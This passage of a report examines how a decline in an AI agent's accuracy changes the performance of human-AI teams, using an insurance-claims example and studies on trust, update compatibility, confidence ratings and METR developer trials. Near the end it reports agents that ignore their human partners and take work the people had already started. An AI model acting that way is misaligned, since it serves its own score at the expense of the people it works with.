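In the last five decisions, only four of the 48 players (8.3%) who had done well enough before the fall to allow a comparison regained at least 90% of their earlier performance. Performance improved by an average of 12 percentage points between the first five decisions after the fall and the last five (95% confidence interval: 5 to 19 points). The experiment ended there, so we don't know whether the players would eventually have ignored the adviser completely.

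They would probably have been right to do so. Joint accuracy was 20.8%, so anyone who could choose a good move alone more often than that would have done better without the adviser. Similarly, once the insurance assessor's agent falls below its break-even accuracy of 70%, she does better without it than by using it as before. If she stops consulting the agent, she loses 7.5 points when it is 85% accurate and gains five when it is 60% accurate.

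A fall of 60 points should be easy to notice. Holland and Neyedli used smaller steps in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025). Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, when the split was 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer for each image. For one group, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points, with 50 images at each level. For the other group, it rose in the same steps. Everyone learned the right answer after every image.

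Neither group's trust changed significantly from one accuracy level to the next, even with this constant feedback, and the group that started with the perfect assistant reported more trust throughout. Participants' performance did rise and fall with the assistant's, more strongly in the group whose assistant got worse. If that group had stopped relying on the assistant, its performance should have levelled off at what participants could do alone. Holland and Neyedli think a good first impression made people less critical of the assistant later.

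This means the insurance company might miss the problem if it only surveyed assessors about their trust in the agent, because they might report the same trust before and after an update while their decisions got steadily worse. This also suggests that staff who are used to an excellent agent may be slower to adjust than staff who have always had a mediocre one.

### Working harder to make up for a worse agent

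Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to explain how a worse agent could lead to better decisions. Checking the agent's advice takes effort, so a person checks only when she has enough doubt. Suppose she checks whenever the advice has less than a 90% chance of being right. If the chance is 92%, she follows the advice and is right 92% of the time. If it falls to 85%, she checks. Dell'Acqua assumes that checking always gives the right answer, so the person's accuracy rises to 100%.

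The result depends heavily on that last assumption, which Dell'Acqua made for simplicity. If checking gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the person in this example would do worse by checking than by following the 85% agent. Her extra effort can make up for a decline in the agent's quality only if she can recognise its mistakes without overturning too many of its right answers.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and was told to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew which judgments were correct. Recruiters worked with one of three algorithms or with none. The algorithms were right about 75%, 85% and 99% of the time, according to the HBS AI Institute's summary of the study, *Is AI Making Your Team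 Lazy?* Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

The recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned algorithm. After each of these decisions, they learned whether they had been right. Dell'Acqua's main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which the recruiters judged without feedback. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm followed it less often than those with the 85% algorithm. They also clicked to reveal more of each application, though this difference was less clear than the difference in time spent.

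More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the benefit of the weaker algorithm. With the 75% algorithm they did better than less experienced recruiters, but with the 85% and near-perfect algorithms they did worse. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their greater tendency to think for themselves, which helps when the algorithm makes many mistakes and hurts when it makes almost none. A company with experienced staff might therefore lose less from a decline than one with novices, but also gain less from an improvement.

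### Doubts about the recruiter experiment

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins uses the study's regression results to estimate that the recruiters were 72.3% accurate without an algorithm, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate algorithm and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate one. On these estimates, a fall of ten percentage points in the algorithm's accuracy raised the team's accuracy by one point, a sensitivity of −0.1. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the recruiters did about equally well with either algorithm.

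The HBS AI Institute calls the weaker algorithm's advantage "clear and striking", but Collins notes that it barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance even on the scale that accounted for confidence. Dell'Acqua says he registered both measures before the experiment, though Collins could not check this because the registration was under embargo.

Collins also questions whether recruiters with the better algorithm had really "fallen asleep". If they had simply followed it, they would have been right about 85% of the time, but they were right only 74.4% of the time. Even if they made the wrong decision every time the algorithm was wrong, they must also have overruled it on at least one in eight of the applications where it was right. They may have paid too little attention to correct its mistakes, but they weren't simply accepting its advice. Collins concludes that the company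 would do better to remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one.

His most important objection concerns what Dell'Acqua told the recruiters. Those with the 85% algorithm read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while those with the 75% algorithm read that it had been performing "well" and had made "some" mistakes. The descriptions also differed in how pleased the company was with the algorithm's choices. Any of these words could have changed how hard the recruiters worked, and Collins suspects they mattered more than the percentages. He doubts a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, but is more confident about the differences in time and effort.

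Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle experiment was not a repeat, but they found signs of the same inattention. People with the 90% aid accepted more of its wrong advice than people with the 65% aid. This less careful checking reduced the better aid's advantage, but people who used it still made more accurate decisions overall, and made them faster.

The evidence that people work harder with a weaker agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make better decisions. Dell'Acqua does not advise companies to install worse algorithms, according to the HBS AI Institute. The institute suggests keeping people attentive in other ways, such as marking borderline cases as uncertain or asking people for their own view before showing them the recommendation.

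### How people find out about a decline

When an agent's accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, it makes one more mistake in every 20 claims, which is much harder to notice than the collapse in the chess experiment. Even an assessor who kept perfect records would need to know the outcomes of about 250 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a conventional statistical test. If she hears only about decisions that claimants appeal, she may not notice for a long time.

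A small, unannounced decline therefore probably won't change the assessor's habits at first, in which case the team loses no more than the agent's gross loss. The team could lose more if the agent makes a memorable mistake, because the assessor may then reject its advice on many other claims. The company can check its records for this if assessors enter their own answers before seeing the agent's. Assessors who had abandoned the agent would reject more of its advice, whether right or wrong, while those checking it more carefully would spend longer on each claim and reject more wrong advice in particular.

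If the company announces the change, the wording may also affect the team. The company could tell some assessors only the new accuracy, give others the same figure with a warning about the kinds of claims the agent gets wrong, and compare their decisions. Collins proposes a similar test in which the recruiters with the better algorithm would read the more cautious description written for the weaker one. If the wording alone made them more attentive, a company could get the extra effort without using a worse agent.

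## Checking which cases the agent newly gets wrong

A new version of an agent can get some claims wrong that the old version got right, and vice versa. The *net change* is the difference in overall accuracy, while the *gross change* counts the newly wrong and newly right claims separately. Two versions with the same accuracy can lead to very different team performance, because the assessor may catch one version's mistakes and miss the other's.

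### Net and gross change

Suppose the insurance company runs both versions of its agent on the same 1,000 claims. The new version gets 60 claims wrong that the old one got right and gets 40 right that the old one got wrong, so its accuracy is two percentage points lower.

The assessor uses the agent's advice as before. She tends to follow it on the 60 newly wrong claims, because the agent used to handle that kind of claim well. As a result, the team gets 30 claims wrong that it used to get right. The 40 newly right claims are of a kind the old version often got wrong, but she was already deciding most of these correctly herself, so the team gets only 4 more of them right.

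| Claims | Agent alone | Person and agent together |
|---|---|---|
| Newly wrong | 60 lost | 30 lost |
| Newly right | 40 gained | 4 gained |
| Net change | 20 lost (2 points) | 26 lost (2.6 points) |

The team's sensitivity is 1.3, even though the assessor's habits are the same. The team still loses much less than the agent's gross loss of six points, which is the most a team can lose while people use advice as before.

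The team lost more than the agent did because few of the agent's gains helped the team. Only four of the 40 claims that the agent newly got right changed the final decision. Of the 60 that the agent newly got wrong, the assessor corrected 30, and the other 30 led to wrong final decisions. If half of the gains and a tenth of the losses had affected the final decisions instead, the team would have gained 20 claims and lost six, so it would have done better with the worse agent.

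The team can also do worse when the supplier reports no decline. If the new version lost 50 claims and gained 50, the team would lose 25 claims and gain five at the same rates, a net loss of two points. If the new version lost 40 and gained 60, the team would do 1.4 points worse even though the agent did two points better.

To find the claims that only the new version gets wrong, the company needs both versions' answers to the same claims, as well as their accuracy. If the agent is a language model, its answers may vary from one run to the next, so the company should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance. It can then sort the claims the agent newly gets wrong by type and check how often assessors have caught the agent's mistakes on each type. The company's records will contain few mistakes on the types the old version handled well, so it may have to show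 assessors some of the new mistakes to see how often they catch them.

### Updates that break what people have learned

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may make worse decisions for some of those patients.

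Researchers tested this idea in a game where online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An agent named Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned four cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also click "compute" to get the right answer, but earned nothing if they did. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

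Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new kind of error. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of on all blue squares. These workers scored higher than workers whose agent stayed at 80%. For other workers, the updated Marvin failed on objects it had previously got right, and they scored lower than the workers whose agent stayed at 80%.

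The payments made new errors especially costly. A worker who knew all of Marvin's mistakes could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, but accepting one new mistake lost as much as accepting four right recommendations earned. The harm would probably be smaller if right and wrong decisions mattered equally. Workers also saw the result of each decision, unlike an assessor who hears only about appeals. Their performance stabilized again as they learned the new pattern of mistakes.

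Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a *compatibility score*:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

If the insurance agent used to get 900 of the 1,000 claims right and now gets 60 of those 900 wrong, its compatibility score, C, is 840/900, or 93%. The agent's gross loss is its old accuracy times 1 − C, which gives the same six points as before.

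A high score limits how much the team can lose if people use advice as before, but a low score doesn't mean the team will do worse, because people may catch the new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also call an update "locally compatible" with an individual user if it introduces no errors on cases where she trusted the old version and it was right. This is closer to what the company needs to know, but the company would have to find out which cases each assessor trusts the agent on.

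Ordinary training does not ensure compatibility. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Routine updates may be more compatible, since few involve 25 times as much training data.

The researchers also trained the new model with an added penalty for mistakes on cases the old model had got right. This could improve compatibility considerably with little loss of accuracy. A company that buys its agent can't retrain it but can ask the supplier for the compatibility score or calculate the score itself.

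### Evidence the person already has

New mistakes also matter more when they affect evidence the person doesn't have. If the assessor and the agent both rely on the same repair estimate, she learns less from their agreement than if the agent had checked a database she can't see. Kong and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically for decisions with two possible answers.

In the model, *capability* is the amount of evidence the person or the agent has, which determines how accurate each is alone. *Overlap* is the share of the agent's evidence that the person already has. *Trust* is the weight she gives the agent's evidence, and a weight of 1 means she does not discount it. *Neglect of overlap* means treating the agent's evidence as new when she already has some of it. A person who neglects overlap completely counts the shared evidence twice.

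If τ_H and τ_A are the capabilities of the person and the agent, β is trust and λ is overlap, the accuracy of a team with complete neglect is:

T = Φ[(τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A))]

Φ converts the strength of the evidence into a probability of being right, using the normal distribution. Working alone, the person has an accuracy of Φ(√(τ_H/2)) and the agent has an accuracy of Φ(√(τ_A/2)). More overlap makes the denominator larger, which lowers the team's accuracy.

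In the model, with enough overlap, the person alone does best if the agent is weak, the team does best if the agent is somewhat better, and the agent alone does best if it is strong. For an assessor who is right 80% of the time, trusts the agent fully and neglects a 90% overlap, the formula shows the team doing best when the agent's accuracy is between about 77% and 81%. If she combined the evidence perfectly, the team would never do worse than the assessor or the agent alone.

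A stronger agent can lower the team's accuracy when overlap is above 1 − β/2, which is 50% for someone with full trust. In the example with 90% overlap, an agent with no evidence leaves the assessor's accuracy at 80%. As the agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, the team's accuracy falls to 79%, because the agent adds little new evidence and the assessor counts the evidence they share twice. If the agent improves further, the team's accuracy recovers. The effect is small and occurs with agents much weaker than the person.

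Changes in overlap can have a much larger effect. The table uses the same formula for the same assessor.

| Agent accuracy | Overlap | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 85.2% |
| 75% | 30% | 83.4% |
| 80% | 90% | 80.6% |
| 78% | 90% | 80.1% |

The team does better with the 75% agent that has little overlap than with the 80% agent that has a lot. If an update took the agent from the first row to the last, the agent would lose two points and the team about five, a sensitivity of about 2.5. The assessor would still combine the evidence in the same way, but the agent would have lost most of the information that only it had. Such a large change in overlap is probably rare in a single update, but it could happen if the agent lost access to a database.

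Alex Moehring, a researcher on a radiology study described by Wharton Human AI Research, found that radiologists gave the diagnostic tool too little weight and didn't account for information that both they and the tool had. He suggests that a slightly weaker tool trained on independent information could sometimes produce a better team.

### What the model finds in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, which they say covers 643 workers. Their main estimates come from the same answer-first cases as before, which involve 315 workers. The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with the chatbot. They gave the chatbot's evidence only an estimated 28.5% of the weight that a rational decision-maker would (95% confidence interval 24.6% to 32.2%).

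The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the workers' level of trust, a stronger agent could lower their accuracy only if overlap was above about 86%, so ChatBench doesn't test the model's most surprising prediction. The data also contradict the assumption that workers neglect overlap completely, although they can't show precisely how much workers neglect it.

Workers treated the two chatbots much alike. The benefit was eight points larger with GPT-4o, and the researchers attribute about 93% of that difference to the model's greater capability (95% confidence interval: 68% to 148%). Workers saw only an unnamed "AI Chatbot", so this is some evidence that people use a weaker agent much as they would a stronger one when they aren't told it is weaker.

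Trusting the chatbot more would have helped workers only with the stronger model, GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the chatbot's when they disagreed, based on the worker's confidence and the chatbot's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the workers followed the chatbot in 70% of disagreements. The rule followed it in 92% and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read Llama's reasoning, which probably helped them reject its mistakes.

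### The gap between the two models in each subject

The 25-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrank to nine or five points when people used them. Chang and colleagues also give results for each subject, and the table shows the gap in percentage points, calculated from their rounded accuracies. The two sensitivities are for people who went straight to the chatbot and for people who first tried the question alone.

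| Subject | Gap alone | Gap, straight to chatbot | Gap, tried first | Sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0.55 and 0 |
| High school mathematics | 21 | 8 | 9 | 0.38 and 0.43 |
| College mathematics | 32 | 6 | 4 | 0.19 and 0.13 |
| Conceptual physics | 35 | 17 | 11 | 0.49 and 0.31 |
| Moral scenarios | 23 | 7 | 4 | 0.30 and 0.17 |

The team's accuracy fell less than the agent's in every subject, for different reasons. On the moral questions, Llama alone was right only 49% of the time, but its users were right 72% to 74% of the time. They had scored 79% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. These users seem to have avoided many of Llama's mistakes.

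In college mathematics, by contrast, the sensitivity is low because people lost much of the stronger model's advantage. GPT-4o alone was right 73% of the time, but its users were right only 52% of the time, compared with 46% to 48% for Llama's users. The differences between subjects are uncertain because the accuracies in college mathematics have standard errors of up to eight points.

These results also show why testing the agent alone can miss the cases that matter. In just 34% of conversations, users copied the question closely, received an answer and submitted it. The agent's accuracy on a question when tested alone was only moderately correlated (about 0.45) with its users' accuracy on the same question. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if both accuracies had come from the same distribution.

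The researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Ambiguous questions, such as mathematics problems with information left out, were a main cause.

The reverse also happened. When users correctly answered questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time, the model had given them the right answer in nearly half of the conversations. If assessors type their own questions to the insurance agent, the company should therefore compare the two versions on the questions assessors type. If the agent reads the claim file directly, a test on the same files is a better guide.

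### Whether the agent signals its doubt

New mistakes do less damage if the agent gives them low confidence ratings and the assessor can see those ratings. In the extreme case, the ratings separate right advice from wrong advice perfectly. She can then follow all the right advice and decide the other claims herself. If her accuracy on those claims is h, the team's accuracy is:

T = a + (1 − a)·h

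If she were right on 80% of claims unaided, she would reach 98% with a 90% agent and 97% with an 85% agent, so her sensitivity would be only 0.2. But if the 90% agent's confidence ratings became useless and she had no other way to tell its good advice from its bad, her best option would be to follow it every time and be right on 90% of claims. The team's accuracy would fall by eight points even though the agent's accuracy had not changed.

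*Beyond Accuracy* tested how people use an agent's confidence ratings. Its 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common colour, then saw an agent's answer and confidence rating and could revise their choice. The experiment measured the quality of the ratings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings are uninformative, and 1 means they perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

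| Agent accuracy | AUC | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 10 |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 14 |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 20 |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 25 |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 21 |

People with the 55% agent ended up more accurate than people with three of the four 66% agents, because the 55% agent's ratings were more informative. Part of this lead came from their more accurate first answers, particularly against the agent whose AUC was 0.89, where the two groups' gains differed by only one point. The differences remained statistically significant after controlling for whether each first answer was right.

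This trade-off depends on the person's own judgment being better than chance. Otherwise, she should always follow the agent, and the confidence ratings make no difference. The experiment also made it easier to use the ratings well, because participants learned the right answer after each of 100 trials.

A real decline may damage accuracy and the confidence signal together. *Beyond Accuracy* also compared 102 variants of language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC. This suggests that the company should not assume a less accurate version will have an equally good confidence signal, although the comparison is between different models and doesn't show what happens when a supplier updates one.

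### When people take over the doubtful cases

Even a good confidence signal helps only if people can do something useful with the cases the agent is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on 122 questions for which the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions covered factual knowledge, reasoning about long texts and detecting deception. Some participants answered without help, while others saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each ("top-2 assistance").

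Top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance, citing participants' tendency to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. But on the questions the model got wrong, people did no worse overall than they had without help. The suggestions therefore didn't help them catch the model's mistakes, but the accuracy figures don't show that the suggestions misled them on balance. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of the model's mistakes.

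The model's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions it would get wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the wider set of test questions, assigning each question to people or to the model according to their confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%, from 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even perfect assignment could have added only about nine percentage points.

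Before accepting an update, the insurance company can compare the agent's confidence on the 60 newly wrong claims with its confidence on the claims it still gets right. If the ratings are similar, assessors will have no warning of the new mistakes. If the ratings on the newly wrong claims are clearly lower, the company should still check that assessors can decide those claims correctly, because sending them claims they can't judge will use up their time without recovering the lost accuracy.

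## Allowing for many steps, shared action and repair

So far the assessor has made one decision on each claim. Suppose the insurance company now uses an agent to process whole claims in 20 steps, such as reading the policy, requesting documents, calculating the payment and writing to the claimant. A mistake at any step can make the outcome wrong, so a small fall in accuracy at each step can greatly reduce the number of claims handled correctly.

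### How errors compound over 20 steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the probability that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of its 20-step claims correctly. At 97% per step, it completes only 54% correctly.

The assessor can reduce this loss by checking the agent's work. If she catches a share c of its mistakes and corrects them before the next step, a step goes wrong only when the agent makes a mistake and she misses it. The share of claims completed correctly is then:

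[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

| Share of mistakes caught | Claims completed, 99% per step | Claims completed, 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 54% |
| 50% | 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 96% | 89% |

If an assessor catches 80% of the mistakes, a fifth remain, so a 20-step claim is about as risky as an unchecked claim of four steps. With her help, the agent's decline raises that risk by seven percentage points instead of 27.

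If her catch rate also drops to 50%, completion falls from 96% to 74%. The worse agent alone would lower completion by seven points, and the worse checking alone by six. Together they lower it by 22, because she misses a larger share of three times as many mistakes. To keep completion at 96%, she would have to catch 93% of the mistakes.

Her catch rate could fall because she doesn't recognise the new kinds of mistakes, or because she has no time to check for more of them. Reduced vigilance is a less likely cause, since people tend to check an agent more closely when they know it is weaker.

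The team's sensitivity depends on whether the company measures the agent's accuracy per step or per claim. With a constant 80% catch rate, a two-point fall in accuracy per step lowers the team's completion rate by 7.4 points, a sensitivity of 3.7. The same fall would lower the completion rate of the agent alone by 27 points, so the team's sensitivity measured per claim is only 0.27. When a supplier reports a two-point fall in accuracy per step, finished work may therefore have fallen by much more.

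### What long agent tasks show about independence

Mistakes are probably not independent in practice, because some claims are harder than others. Suppose the agent still gets 97% of steps right on average, but 99% on half of the claims and 95% on the other half. It would complete 59% of claims without help instead of 54%, because more of its mistakes would fall on claims that already contained one.

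Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fit this pattern. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If each longer task amounted to two independent shorter ones, the agents would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. In March, they completed an estimated 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% expected under the same assumption.

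The agents' success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Such variation would make mistakes cluster in certain tasks. But the agents may also have corrected some of their own mistakes, or researchers may have given them different kinds of work in the longer tasks. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

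The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A company could hardly detect a small decline with such an imprecise estimate.

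The benchmark tasks also differ from the claims process. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges none of its tasks involve other autonomous agents and very few punish mistakes. An agent may do well on tasks that let it try again, yet do badly on a claim where it has already sent the wrong letter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark suggests.

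The insurance company should therefore count how many claims the agent completes correctly instead of multiplying its per-step accuracy over 20 steps. The formula is still useful for showing how much depends on the assessor's checking.

### Whether later steps put mistakes right

The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a missed mistake later. An experiment with teams of language models suggests that whether someone does depends on how easy the mistake is to notice. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 1,000 tasks each. In each task, the model had to get facts from other agents, each with its own private records. It used them to decide which of three candidates, if any, met a set of conditions, and then to calculate a figure such as a salary package.

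Every task came in four versions. In the first, all the colleagues answered properly. In each of the other three, one colleague ignored the first request, left out a necessary detail, or gave a plausible answer from the wrong context, such as a clearance for April when the task required March. The model could always get the missing or correct information by asking again. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models got right.

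| Model | Reliable colleagues | No reply | Missing detail | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 97.4% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 99.1% | 88.5% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 89.3% | 73.8% | 14.5% |

All but one of the 13 models lost less than four points when a colleague failed to reply. The models lost between 6 and 79 points when they received an answer from the wrong context. The assumption that nobody corrects a mistake later is therefore too pessimistic for obvious gaps, but nearly right for some models when the mistake looks plausible.

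GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher than Claude Opus 5 with reliable colleagues, but 45 points lower when one colleague gave an answer from the wrong context. It followed up on such answers in 47% of tasks, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 5. A company that compared only the scores with reliable colleagues would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was much worse at recovering from a colleague's mistake.

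Huang et al. also tested tasks in which three colleagues each failed in a different way. GPT-5.6 Sol got 20% of these right and Gemini 3.8 Flash 45%. Based on the models' scores on the single failures, they would have got about 35% and 66% right if the three failures had acted independently. This rough comparison suggests that several faults together can do more damage than the formula predicts, whereas OpenAI's figures suggest that long tasks can go better than it predicts.

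People in this study only checked that the tasks made sense and had solutions. None worked as partners, so the insurance company can't use the results to estimate what share of mistakes its assessors would catch. But the results suggest that the company should find out whether a worse agent leaves more steps visibly unfinished or completes more steps in ways that look plausible but are wrong.

### The time it takes to repair mistakes

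Even if the assessor catches every mistake, a worse agent slows her down. Suppose a task takes her 20 minutes alone. With the agent it takes 5 minutes, plus another 30 whenever the agent fails, because she has to find the mistake, undo it and do the task herself. Her average time in minutes is 5 + 30(1 − a), where a is the agent's accuracy.

With an agent that is right 90% of the time, she needs 8 minutes per task on average and saves 12. If the agent's accuracy falls to 80%, she needs 11 minutes and saves 9. Her average repair time doubles from 3 minutes to 6, but she loses only a quarter of the time saved. At 50% accuracy, she needs 20 minutes with or without the agent.

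The result depends heavily on how long repairs take, how much checking she does and how quickly she works alone. The table shows how the result changes when only one of these varies at a time.

| Case | Minutes saved at 90% | Minutes saved at 80% | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 9 | 50% |
| Repairs take 60 minutes | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Every task needs 5 minutes of checking | 7 | 4 | 67% |
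| The assessor needs only 14 minutes alone | 6 | 3 | 70% |

The same ten-point decline removes a quarter of the benefit in the original example, but two-thirds of it if repairs take an hour. As with accuracy, the share of the benefit lost depends on how far above break-even the agent started. The calculation leaves out mistakes that nobody finds and actions that nobody can undo, which can do far more harm than the loss of the assessor's time.

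### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers worked more slowly when allowed to use AI coding tools but believed the tools had saved them time. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, which averaged two hours, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, mainly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

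Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Developers could choose not to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had recognised it.

The projects had strict standards, and another developer usually reviewed the finished code. Poor AI output was therefore more likely to slow developers down than to lower the quality of the final work, as in the repair example. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

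An agent that failed on 56% of tasks would make the assessor in the original example 9% slower than she is alone. But her case isn't directly comparable with the developers', since they see many suggestions during a task and can reject a bad one in seconds. The developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That equals about 11% of the time the tasks would have taken without AI, so this work alone cannot explain the slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time than without AI.

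The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. This fits the last row of the table, where a person who works faster alone needs a better agent to break even. But Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data for firm conclusions about particular kinds of task.

AI tools have improved greatly since then, and METR has tried to repeat the measurement. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster. The confidence intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

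These results probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made this worse. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The tasks missing from the experiment may have been more like these.

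The change from a slowdown to a probable speedup is consistent with the tools having crossed their break-even point. But METR didn't compare better and worse versions of the same tool, and the developers, tasks and pay also changed, so the trials don't show how much time people would lose if an agent got slightly worse.

METR has since turned to surveys, which have a different problem. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR suspects that people use AI to do extra tasks that wouldn't otherwise have been worth their time. An assessor who saves 12 minutes may likewise spend them on something the company doesn't need. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in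 value of any group.

Individual speedups can also overstate what a whole organisation gains. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had access to internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

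### Acting on a prediction of the other partner

The assessor can see what the agent has done when she repairs a mistake, but when they work at the same time, each has to predict what the other will do next. Suppose they share a queue of claims, and she leaves the injury claims alone because the agent always takes them first. An update then makes the agent take whichever claim it can finish fastest. It finishes more claims per hour in the supplier's tests, but in the office it sometimes takes claims she has already started, while the injury claims wait.

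Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration: Trade-offs Between Performance and Preferences*, found a similar conflict in a computer game. A person and an agent collected points by intercepting moving targets, and each target disappeared once either of them reached it. One of the five agents ignored its partner's intentions and earned more points than any other agent, but its human partners earned the fewest, partly because it took targets they were already chasing.

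A more considerate agent earned fewer points itself, but its partner earned most of those points instead, so the team's score changed little. With up to 15 targets on the screen, teams with the considerate agent scored slightly higher than those with the inconsiderate one, though the difference was not statistically convincing. With up to five targets, they scored slightly lower. When participants chose between two agents they had played with, they picked the inconsiderate one 20% to 23% of the time.

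People may also coordinate badly with a capable partner because they believe it is a machine. This may be why teams in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin et al., 2025) did worse with a supposed AI that a human expert secretly controlled. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one part of its movement and saw only part of the view. Ten teams had only human members, and the other 12 included the supposed AI, called Alice.

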